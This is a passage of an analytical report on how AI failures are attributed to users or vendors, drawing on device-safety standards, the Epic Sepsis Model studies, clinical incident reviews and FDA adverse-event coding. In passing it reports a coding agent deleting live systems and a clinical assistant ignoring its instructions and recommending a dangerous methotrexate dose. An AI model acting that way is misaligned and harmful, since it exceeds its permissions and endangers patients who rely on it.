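IEC 62366-1 separates use error from *abnormal use*, a deliberate act that violates normal use and that the maker could not reasonably do more to address through the design of the controls and displays. A nurse who silences an alarm because it sounds falsely forty times a shift acts deliberately, but the maker could have designed a better alarm, so her act is not abnormal use. The standard also separates use errors from malfunctions. The Therac-25 operator in Texas made a use error when she typed "x" instead of "e", and she corrected it. The machine's failure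 to register the correction was a malfunction, so the overdose was not a use error.

None of this binds the maker of a general chatbot that isn't sold as a medical device. The categories are also harder to apply to chatbots. An infusion pump's manual makes its "normal use" fairly clear, but people use ChatGPT for homework, tax questions and confessions, and OpenAI encourages most of these uses.

### Safer design before warnings

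ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out the order in which makers should try to reduce those risks. They should first make the design itself safer. If a risk remains, they should add protective measures, such as alarms or automatic cut-offs. Warnings, instructions and, where appropriate, training come last. A maker can combine all of these, but is not allowed to go straight to a warning because it is cheaper.

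The order follows from how each measure fails. A warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts on it under pressure. The FDA's guidance notes that the label may not be to hand and that people forget their training. An interlock that stops a machine from firing the wrong beam doesn't depend on the user in this way, and the Therac-25 showed the danger of leaving interlocks out.

The table applies the order to the cases above. None of it comes from the vendors, and some of the design changes may be hard to build.

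| Case | Safer design | Protective measure | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face search | A default threshold of 99% | A second person must confirm each match | Guidance that recommends 99% |
| Coding agent | An agent that cannot delete live systems | A colleague must approve the change | Advice on setting permissions |
| Chatbot and a user in distress | Safeguards that hold up in long conversations | An alert to a parent or chosen contact | Terms of use and a hotline number |

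In all three cases, the vendor's first public response or its legal defence pointed to the last column. Amazon's approval rule and OpenAI's later changes belong in columns further left.

### Foreseeable misuse in law

ISO 14971 also requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, which may be intentional, according to a note to the definition. The European Union's AI Act has a similar definition, covering use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to assess those risks and address them in much the same order, with design first and information last.

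This closes a gap that vendors could otherwise exploit, because they write the statement of intended purpose and can narrow it so that more of their customers' behaviour counts as misuse. The maker of the X-ray program in the earlier example could write "not for portable images" on page 40 of the manual, but under the Act it would still have to consider that hospitals with portable machines will use the program on those images. However, the definition depends on the word "reasonably", and vendors and regulators will disagree about what people can be expected to do with a product that has almost unlimited uses.

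American courts often take a similar approach in product cases. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes recent decisions in which judges look at particular features and ask about warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs, without first deciding whether software in general is a product. Companies that eventually win on legal grounds may still have to hand over their internal testing and risk assessments first, which may be as useful as a verdict to outsiders who want to know what caused a failure.

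Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither a hospital nor its vendor can use that defence against a patient. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. This means a vendor can still argue that the user misused the system. The law might even make that argument more attractive, since companies can no longer blame the AI.

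### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker at the operator's expense.

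Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A control room light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not it did. The valve stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut and made the accident worse. Early accounts put much of the blame on them.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona fits the pattern, though not perfectly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators agreed that her inattention was the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about their automation bias. They found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

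The driver neglected her duty, so she was not merely a scapegoat. Elish's idea is most useful for judging whether a proposed fix is enough. Replacing one distracted driver would have left every other driver with the same dull task and the same software.

### When the user really is at fault

Some users set out to cause harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's allegation that a man used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports calling her dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. If that is true, he is responsible for it, however "use error" is defined. OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts. The woman complains that the chatbot let him produce convincing documents faster and in greater volume than he otherwise could have. That can be true even if he is guilty, and it points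 to a second remedy, which is to detect such abuse sooner.

In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the right to free speech does not protect the company. Much will depend on what the gunman typed, because a company can act on a stated plan but not on a question that any student might ask.

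Users also know things about their wards and patients that the vendor cannot, and they have their own duties. Some of these duties come with a professional licence, and the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A vendor can fairly complain if a hospital ignored a clear warning about a specific danger that the vendor could not remove.

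Designing for the worst user has drawbacks for everyone else. To catch a stalker or a gunman early, a company has to inspect the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide with anybody would fail a bereaved parent or a nursing student. Vendors raise these points out of self-interest, but the points are valid.

### A test for telling the cases apart

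IEC 62366-1's idea of abnormal use supplies most of a test. The rest comes from accident investigation, where the psychologist James Reason popularised a *substitution test*. The investigator imagines another person with the same training in the same situation and asks whether that person would probably have done the same. Combined, they give three questions:

1. Did the user intend the harm, or knowingly defeat a safeguard?
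2. Would most people in the same position have acted differently?
3. Had the maker already done what it reasonably could in the design to prevent the harm or limit it?

If the answer to all three is yes, "misuse" is a fair explanation, and the remedy can target the user. A "no" to the second suggests that disciplining one person will not prevent a repeat. If the answer to the third is no, the product needs a change, however badly the user behaved. The test is for choosing a fix, not for deciding who owes damages, which depends on law and on proof of causation.

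The ACLU's test of Rekognition does not count as misuse on any of the three questions. People who leave a default setting alone intend no harm and do what most customers do, and Amazon could have raised the default. The Kiro outage probably doesn't count either, since other engineers had given the agent the same access and Amazon could have required a second approval all along. If the allegations are true, the stalker intended harm and did not act as most customers do. Whether OpenAI could have prevented the harm depends on what it knew about his account and when.

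Raine's case is harder, because the parties disagree about whether he knowingly defeated the safeguards and what effect that had. The other two questions are easier, because many people talk to ChatGPT in distress and OpenAI has since added protections that it had not built when he was using it. Those are sufficient reasons to change the product even if a jury accepts the company's entire defence.

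## How clinicians describe the same errors

In a hospital, the user a vendor might blame is usually a doctor or nurse. Clinicians tend to describe an AI error by its effect on care: the program missed a patient, raised a false alarm, or wrote a plausible sentence that nobody checked. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, starts with missed and wrong diagnoses, then traces them to incorrect training data, poor generalisation or a misreading of the output. The doctors who criticised Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia" error likewise talked mostly about what a colleague might do after reading it.

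An engineer cannot tell from such a description what to repair, but a hospital can use it to test any repair, because staff can count missed patients and false alarms without access to the vendor's code or training data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026). Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in other illnesses. In 2018 the health records company Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The program combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record into a risk score, which it updates every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the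 score that sets off an alert. The program did not need FDA review before its release, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* points out, and nobody had to report to a central body when it failed a patient.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores for 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital with their outcomes. The patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

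The usual measure of such a model's performance is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

The researchers also evaluated alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly in most of the 843 cases it caught, which left 183 patients whom an alert might have helped.

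Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the model would probably have identified these people, "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers had presented them as only 7% of the patients with sepsis. Both descriptions are accurate. A hospital deciding whether to keep the alerts would want to know about both the 183 patients and the 6,128 false alarms.

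Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but he did not call its analysis wrong.

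This target was badly chosen, like that of the software that predicted cost instead of need. A later study of 77,000 patients suggests that the choice mattered a lot. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received any treatment or test.

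### Thresholds and an off switch

Epic called the 2021 test "hypothetical" and objected to the researchers' low threshold. It said that threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The company also told Tech Brew (2021) that the test lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals should do before they switch the model on.

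The first objection addresses only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, a trade-off Epic acknowledged. A different threshold also would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

In 2023 a different study, using data from 2019 and 2020, found that the model's alerts came too late. This time Epic attributed the delay to a threshold several points higher than most of its customers used, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic could have been right both times, since the studies differed, but both replies attributed the problem to a setting that the customer chooses.

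Michigan's nurses got a fix more than a year before the first study appeared, without anyone establishing a cause. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. MedCity News (2021) quoted a concern about "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each alert whether they were failing the patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later found that the nurses' complaint fitted a wider pattern. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the first COVID-19 cases. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. This could have been dataset shift, or the model could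 have been correctly flagging very ill people. The researchers did not measure its accuracy, and they noted that even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward. Pausing the alerts made sense either way, although it also removed whatever help they provided.

The table sets out the remedy that each description implied.

| Who described it, and how | Remedy it implied | Who would do most of the work |
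|---|---|---|
| Epic: the threshold did not suit the staff who would get the alerts | A different threshold | Hospital |
| Epic: the test skipped the necessary preparation | Local evaluation and tuning | Hospital |
| Researchers: the model learned a poor definition of sepsis | New labels and retraining | Epic |
| Researchers: it misses patients and floods staff with alerts | More oversight, and models that outsiders can test | Regulators, vendors and hospitals |
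| Nurses: there are too many alerts | Pausing the alerts | Hospital |

In its first reply, Epic demanded that its customers do more evaluation, while the clinicians were the ones who found fault with the data, or at least the labels. These descriptions do not fit the claim that vendors steer attention towards data and away from evaluation.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, and this time the changes were largely about data. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before using it. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis.

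Epic presented the overhaul as routine improvement. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical study came out, so the study cannot have prompted the work. The company also said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. That may be true, but the definition appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

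*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. The study followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had trained the new version on their own past patients. The old version ran in the background on the same patients, which made the comparison unusually fair. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

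*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local training in the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The studies used different thresholds and somewhat different definitions of sepsis, so the table's rows are only roughly comparable.

| Where and when | Version | AUC per patient | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
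|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | Old | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Old | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | New, with local training | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tufts, 2024 | New, without local training | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, agrees well with these results. This is good evidence for a data remedy, though Epic also switched to a different type of model, and nobody has separated the effects of the changes.

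Hospitals still needed local testing even with better data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores until a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count, so they had no reliable score in time.

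The false alarms also continued, and their number depends on the counting method. The common method uses each patient's highest score, taken from shortly before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, from the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one by that method. But a nurse gets alerts one at a time. When the researchers tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The same scores can therefore lead a vendor to call the model's accuracy excellent and a nurse to call its alerts nearly always wrong.

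Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after a patient's first alert, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend to reduce the alert burden. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Training the model locally might help. The four systems with local training had alert-by-alert AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, but the hospitals and methods also differed.

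None of these tests measured whether fewer patients died. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, so a hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms. The hospital would still have to install the better version. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new model and more than 100 that still had the old one.

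### Reviewing one error at a time

Counting alerts across thousands of patients rarely explains why one patient was harmed. To understand such cases, surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues reconstruct a case that went badly and look for changes in practice without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conferences into a five-step review of errors and near-misses that involve AI.

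1. Someone detects the event, through a clinician's report, a chart review, an audit or routine monitoring.
2. The clinician fills in an intake form. It asks for the tool, the user's role, what went in and what came out, and how the output could have caused harm. It also asks what a safe output would have been.
3. The hospital preserves the evidence, including the prompt, the output, the version of the model, what the screen showed and any logs.
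4. A panel of clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists reviews the case.
5. The panel assigns each corrective action to a named owner with a deadline, and follows it up.

The fourth step produces a classification in four parts. The *trigger* is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the *mechanism* is how the AI or the work around it created a risk. The *clinical pathway* is how this affected care, and the *corrective action* is the remedy. The panel has to fill in all four, so it cannot stop at "bad data" or "the doctor should have checked". If the vendor will not supply the logs or the version number, the panel continues the review using the clinical record and lists the missing information as a weakness to correct.

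One example case concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week and which can kill if taken daily. A 54-year-old woman sees a new doctor and asks for a refill. Her old records give a dose of 10 mg but not how often she takes it, and the label on her pill bottle says daily. The doctor consults an assistant that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, and the assistant recommends 10 mg daily, with folic acid and blood tests in six weeks.

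Mui and colleagues classify the incomplete records and the wrong label as the trigger. They describe the mechanism as the AI deferring to a wrong source and not recognising a well-known hazard, and the clinical pathway as a dangerous recommendation that the doctor might accept. They propose five corrective actions: an automatic check of methotrexate dosing frequency, verification of the medication history, a warning when outside records are incomplete, pharmacist review, and monitoring of similar refills.

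The other four cases, which include a missed interaction with the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic dose that was not adjusted for a child's weight, bring the total to 21 measures. Almost all are checks, prompts, flags and reviews. None of the 21 is retraining, although Mui and colleagues accept that some failures may require it.

A vendor could instead describe the methotrexate case as a failure to follow instructions, because the assistant's standing instructions told it to name any missing information and explain how that would change its advice, and it did neither. If the vendor corrected this, patients at every clinic that uses the model would benefit. An automatic check protects only the clinics that install it, but it works with any model, including future ones, so it makes sense to do both.

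The framework is still a proposal. The team generated its five illustrative cases with language models rather than drawing them from real patients' care. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, who would be expected to understand the categories the same way. Nobody has yet shown that such reviews prevent repeat errors, and they may miss errors in which no clinician notices that AI played a part. A review of one case cannot show how common the error is. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that incident reports include, where possible, how often staff used the system, so that hospitals could calculate error rates.

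### Whom clinicians hold responsible

In recent surveys, clinicians mostly accept responsibility for errors involving AI, though one would expect them to blame the developer if they described errors mainly to protect themselves. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026), a Romanian survey of dentists and other groups, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution; respondents could name more than one. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026), 38% of junior doctors would hold the clinician alone responsible for an adverse event, and none would hold the developer alone responsible. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study of cancer care, said that an error is "always on the radiologist,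 not on the AI".

These answers concern who should be held responsible for an error, not what caused it, and accepting responsibility in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) expected to be held responsible for tools whose design they could not influence. One wished that developers would share the responsibility but thought it unlikely.

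Some clinicians blame the data, as vendors do. In the cancer study, one participant said developers should use large enough datasets and keep false positives down. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory and interviewed 11. The barriers they named included poor data, insufficient training and overreliance.

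Clinicians have interests of their own, most obviously in avoiding liability. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), physicians were asked which of seven regulatory actions would most increase their trust in AI. They ranked clear rules on liability first and surveillance after release second. The survey covered 1,692 physicians, and 88% of those who answered the question wanted a trusted body to validate a tool and monitor it over time. In an earlier survey, physicians' main conditions for adopting AI included assurance that they would not be liable for an algorithm's mistakes, according to HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians' collective temperature on current, planned use of AI*.

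Doctors who want outside validation and protection from liability are asking vendors, regulators and insurers to bear much of the cost, but they may still be right about what patients need. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) notes that the clinician on the ward carries legal risk that manufacturers often disclaim.

Workload also affects how clinicians describe AI errors. Physicians in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) reported that AI often added work, including time spent on its errors. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time but costs the vendor nothing directly, so nurses have a personal reason to complain about false alarms, and the vendor has little reason to count them. But the methotrexate case suggests that clinicians aren't motivated only by self-interest, since the clinic and its pharmacists would do much of the work the remedies require.

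An account that starts with the program's effect on a patient can also leave out what the hospital did. Wong, Currey and colleagues observe that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic's request for local validation was therefore reasonable. Respondents to a survey in Wales (*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, 2025) worried that clinicians might start to blame AI for their own mistakes.

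### Errors that clinicians miss

Clinicians know that they can trust a program too much. In the Emory survey, 79% agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. Experiments support this opinion. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

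Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect the same year in a study of 457 clinicians, published in JAMA. The clinicians made diagnoses from written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop.

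A radiologist who says "the AI suggested the wrong category" would be correct in such a case, but the error came from both the program and the radiologist. Many radiologists in that position would probably have chosen the right category without the suggestion.

The sepsis alerts had the opposite effect. According to STAT, they were so frequent that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. Staff on the same ward can dismiss a noisy alarm and accept a well-written note. Trust also depends on the patient. Of the Emory clinicians, 75% would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. Overreliance may therefore be most common in routine work such as refills, where doctors expect nothing unusual.

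This affects which proposed remedies a hospital should rely on. A pharmacist who reviews the methotrexate refill may trust the assistant as much as the doctor did, especially late in a long shift. An automatic check that blocks daily methotrexate for arthritis does not depend on anyone's attention, but it covers only the drugs and hazards that someone thought to list in advance.

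## How regulators classify AI errors

Someone has to fit a missed diagnosis into a regulator's categories before it enters the official record. In the United States, the main record for medical devices is the FDA's MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Researchers, journalists and lawyers search it to learn how AI devices fail, so whoever fills in the form can influence what they think caused a failure.

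### Who fills in the form

American law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain events involving medical devices. A manufacturer must report, usually within 30 days, any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

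Each report enters the database as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and the category depends partly on luck. If a program misses a collapsed lung, the event counts as a malfunction when a doctor notices in time, but as an injury when nobody notices and the patient is seriously hurt.

The reporter also chooses codes from seven lists. Two describe the device's problem and the part involved, and two describe what happened to the patient. The other three describe what the investigators did, what they found, and what they concluded about the root cause. According to the FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, each code matches one from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common terms.

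Only manufacturers have to use all seven code lists. The hospital's part of the form has four, and none of them covers the cause, according to the FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*. International guidance from IMDRF (2026) describes the conclusion code as the root cause "as determined by the manufacturer". A hospital can give its own opinion in the free text, but a count of the cause codes includes only vendors' explanations.

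Manufacturers also file most of the reports. Australian researchers analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning and found that manufacturers had filed 241, hospitals or other facilities had filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary.

### One missed finding, three codes

Suppose the X-ray program from the earlier example misses a collapsed lung because the patient moved and the image is blurred. The program's check for blurred images failed to reject it, staff did not follow the instructions to retake such images, and the training data contained very few of them. The manufacturer has to choose a code for the device's problem and another for the cause.

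| Code for the problem | What it records | Cause code that would fit | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (false negative) | The program marked the image as clear | AI training/validation process | Add blurred images and retrain |
| Computer software | The check for blurred images did not work | Device design | Patch the check |
| Usage | Staff submitted an image they should have retaken | Failure to follow instructions | Train the staff |

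A careful manufacturer could choose all three, because the form accepts several codes. IMDRF generally wants the most relevant one first. It also wants the problem code to be a factual record of what someone observed. By that standard, "false negative" is the best choice whatever the cause, and any disagreement is then about the cause code, which the hospital does not fill in. None of the three rows leads directly to a limit on bedside use.

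The guidance gives a similar example. An AI program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays misses it in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses. IMDRF codes the problem as a false negative and traces the cause to the "Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process".

This category covers more than the data explanation. The matching code for an investigation's findings covers problems with training "and/or" validation, according to the FDA definition in CISMeF's *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified*, an entry in a French medical catalogue. A vendor could therefore use the same codes whether it trained its program on the wrong patients or failed to test it on the right ones. Counting the codes would not show whether vendors blame data more often than testing, which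 a researcher would need to know to test the claim about vendors' framing.

In the same example, the problem came to light only with version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. If the update introduced the fault, hospitals could have protected patients immediately by returning to the previous version, but the codes that IMDRF selects do not include that information.

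The guidance is less consistent about blaming users. In one example, a patient with an artificial hip falls during intensive sport and the implant breaks. The manufacturer finds no production fault and notes that the instructions forbid sport, so the cause is recorded as "Failure to Follow Instructions", although a manufacturer could easily foresee that some patients will play sport. In another, a powered wheelchair rolls into a road. Its owner had neglected the required brake maintenance, but IMDRF records "Cause Not Established" because nothing linked the brakes to the movement. The second example sets the better standard because it doesn't treat a user's failure to follow instructions as proof that the failure caused the accident.

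Regulators are slow to add new categories. According to IMDRF's release notes (2026), the 2026 edition of the codes added no terms for device problems but reworded 43, including the general term for software. IMDRF accepted 128 of 380 requested changes, according to its progress report (2026). The FDA no longer adds its own codes at manufacturers' request, so anyone who wants a code for a new kind of AI failure has to persuade IMDRF.

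### What 943 reports leave out

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents what it calls the first systematic assessment of how the FDA tracks AI devices already on sale. It links 823 devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a bioMérieux laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. Their own table does not support the 98% figure, because its four largest product categories add up to 82%. Even so, a statistic about "AI devices" from this database mostly describes a handful of products.

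The number of reports about a product does not show how dangerous it is. A maker with many reports may be unusually diligent about filing them, and the database does not record how often people used the product. A product with few reports can still have serious failures. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but both were about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

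None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 90% lacked the location, 22% the date, and 13% the occupation. Location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a program that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients or scanners.

The reports listed 91% of the events as malfunctions, but Babic and colleagues read the descriptions and found that many were mistakes by technicians, analysts or users. One person had tested their blood with expired strips. In another case, HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, gave a reassuring result to a patient who later developed serious chest pain. The company filed the case as an injury and traced the wrong result to an analyst's mistake. HeartFlow employs analysts to review the software's work,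 so the mistake may still have been the vendor's. According to the reports, the only two deaths in the sample were unrelated to the device.

Vendors filed some events that they could have argued were not the device's fault, so they were evidently not using these categories to hide faults in their products. But a count of malfunctions will lead readers to blame the devices, even though the manufacturers' descriptions of those events would often lead them to blame the users. Babic and colleagues found very little oversight that would settle which explanation is right.

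The database also has no way to record dataset shift, because neither a change in a hospital's patients nor a change in how their symptoms relate to disease is an adverse event. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. A hospital would find the fault only by comparing many predictions with patients' outcomes. A regulator who relied on individual reports would see little need for such monitoring. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers provide regular updates to fill this gap.

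### "Data problems" that better training data would not fix

The Australian researchers read their 266 reports, dated from 2015 to October 2021, and assigned each a main contributing problem. The main problem was how the device captured data in 218 reports (82%), an algorithm error in 25, and how people used the device in 18.

In 203 of the 218 events behind the 82% figure, the device captured no data, usually because a machine had broken down. X-ray arms moved without a command, parts overheated, and scans stopped halfway. Only 15 events involved faulty data, such as images with parts cut off. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Better training data would have prevented few, if any, of these 218 events, because the problems were with what went into the device during use. A vendor could still cite the 82% as evidence that AI failures are mostly about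 data.

Problems with use were rare but more likely to harm a patient. Ten of the 18 did so (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), a ratio of about 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Some of this difference may come from reporting, because manufacturers are less likely to hear about user mistakes that hurt nobody.

In five of the 18 cases, people having a heart attack checked their hearts at home with a consumer device, which showed their heart rhythm as normal. The device can detect some irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. Because this limitation is on the labelling, the manufacturer attributed the events to use error. At least one person delayed going to hospital because of the result. Treating the events as use error suggests educating customers as the fix, but someone with chest pain can be expected to find "normal" reassuring, and the company could also change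 what appears beside that word on the screen.

Babic and colleagues also differed from the Australian researchers over which devices to count, because MAUDE does not mark those that use AI. The Australians excluded blood glucose meters after finding no evidence that the meters themselves used machine learning. A glucose monitor accounted for 29% of the reports in Babic and colleagues' sample.

### Recalls and the usage code

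A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because it means a company has decided to correct or remove a product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA had listed by July 2023. Companies had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times, and the paper attributes 75% of the recalls to software.

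The recalls classified as "software" were for problems as varied as flipped images, wrong doses and slow start-up. One was for low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A company might fix low sensitivity with a patch, but it might also need better training data or a different threshold.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. They combined MAUDE reports with field safety notices (manufacturers' announcements of corrective actions) from 18 European countries. They recorded which of the 27 broad problem codes had come up for each device, then estimated how each code related to the time between authorisation and recall.

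Twelve of the recalled devices had recorded usage problems, 11 had software problems and 10 had output problems, though a device could have more than one type. The estimated *hazard ratio* for usage problems was 3.33, meaning that a device with such a problem was about 3.3 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as a similar device without one. The ratio was 3.09 for "insufficient information", the code for a report that does not explain what went wrong.

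Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% *credible interval*, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.97 to 10.71 for usage and from 0.90 to 12.87 for insufficient information. Both intervals include 1, the ratio that would mean no effect. Ren and colleagues used a fairly loose standard, counting an association if the model gave at least an 80% probability to an effect in one direction. Their summary that usage problems "most often triggered recalls" is too strong, because software was only one device behind. The codes also show only whether a problem was on record by the end of the study, so some reports may have followed the recall.

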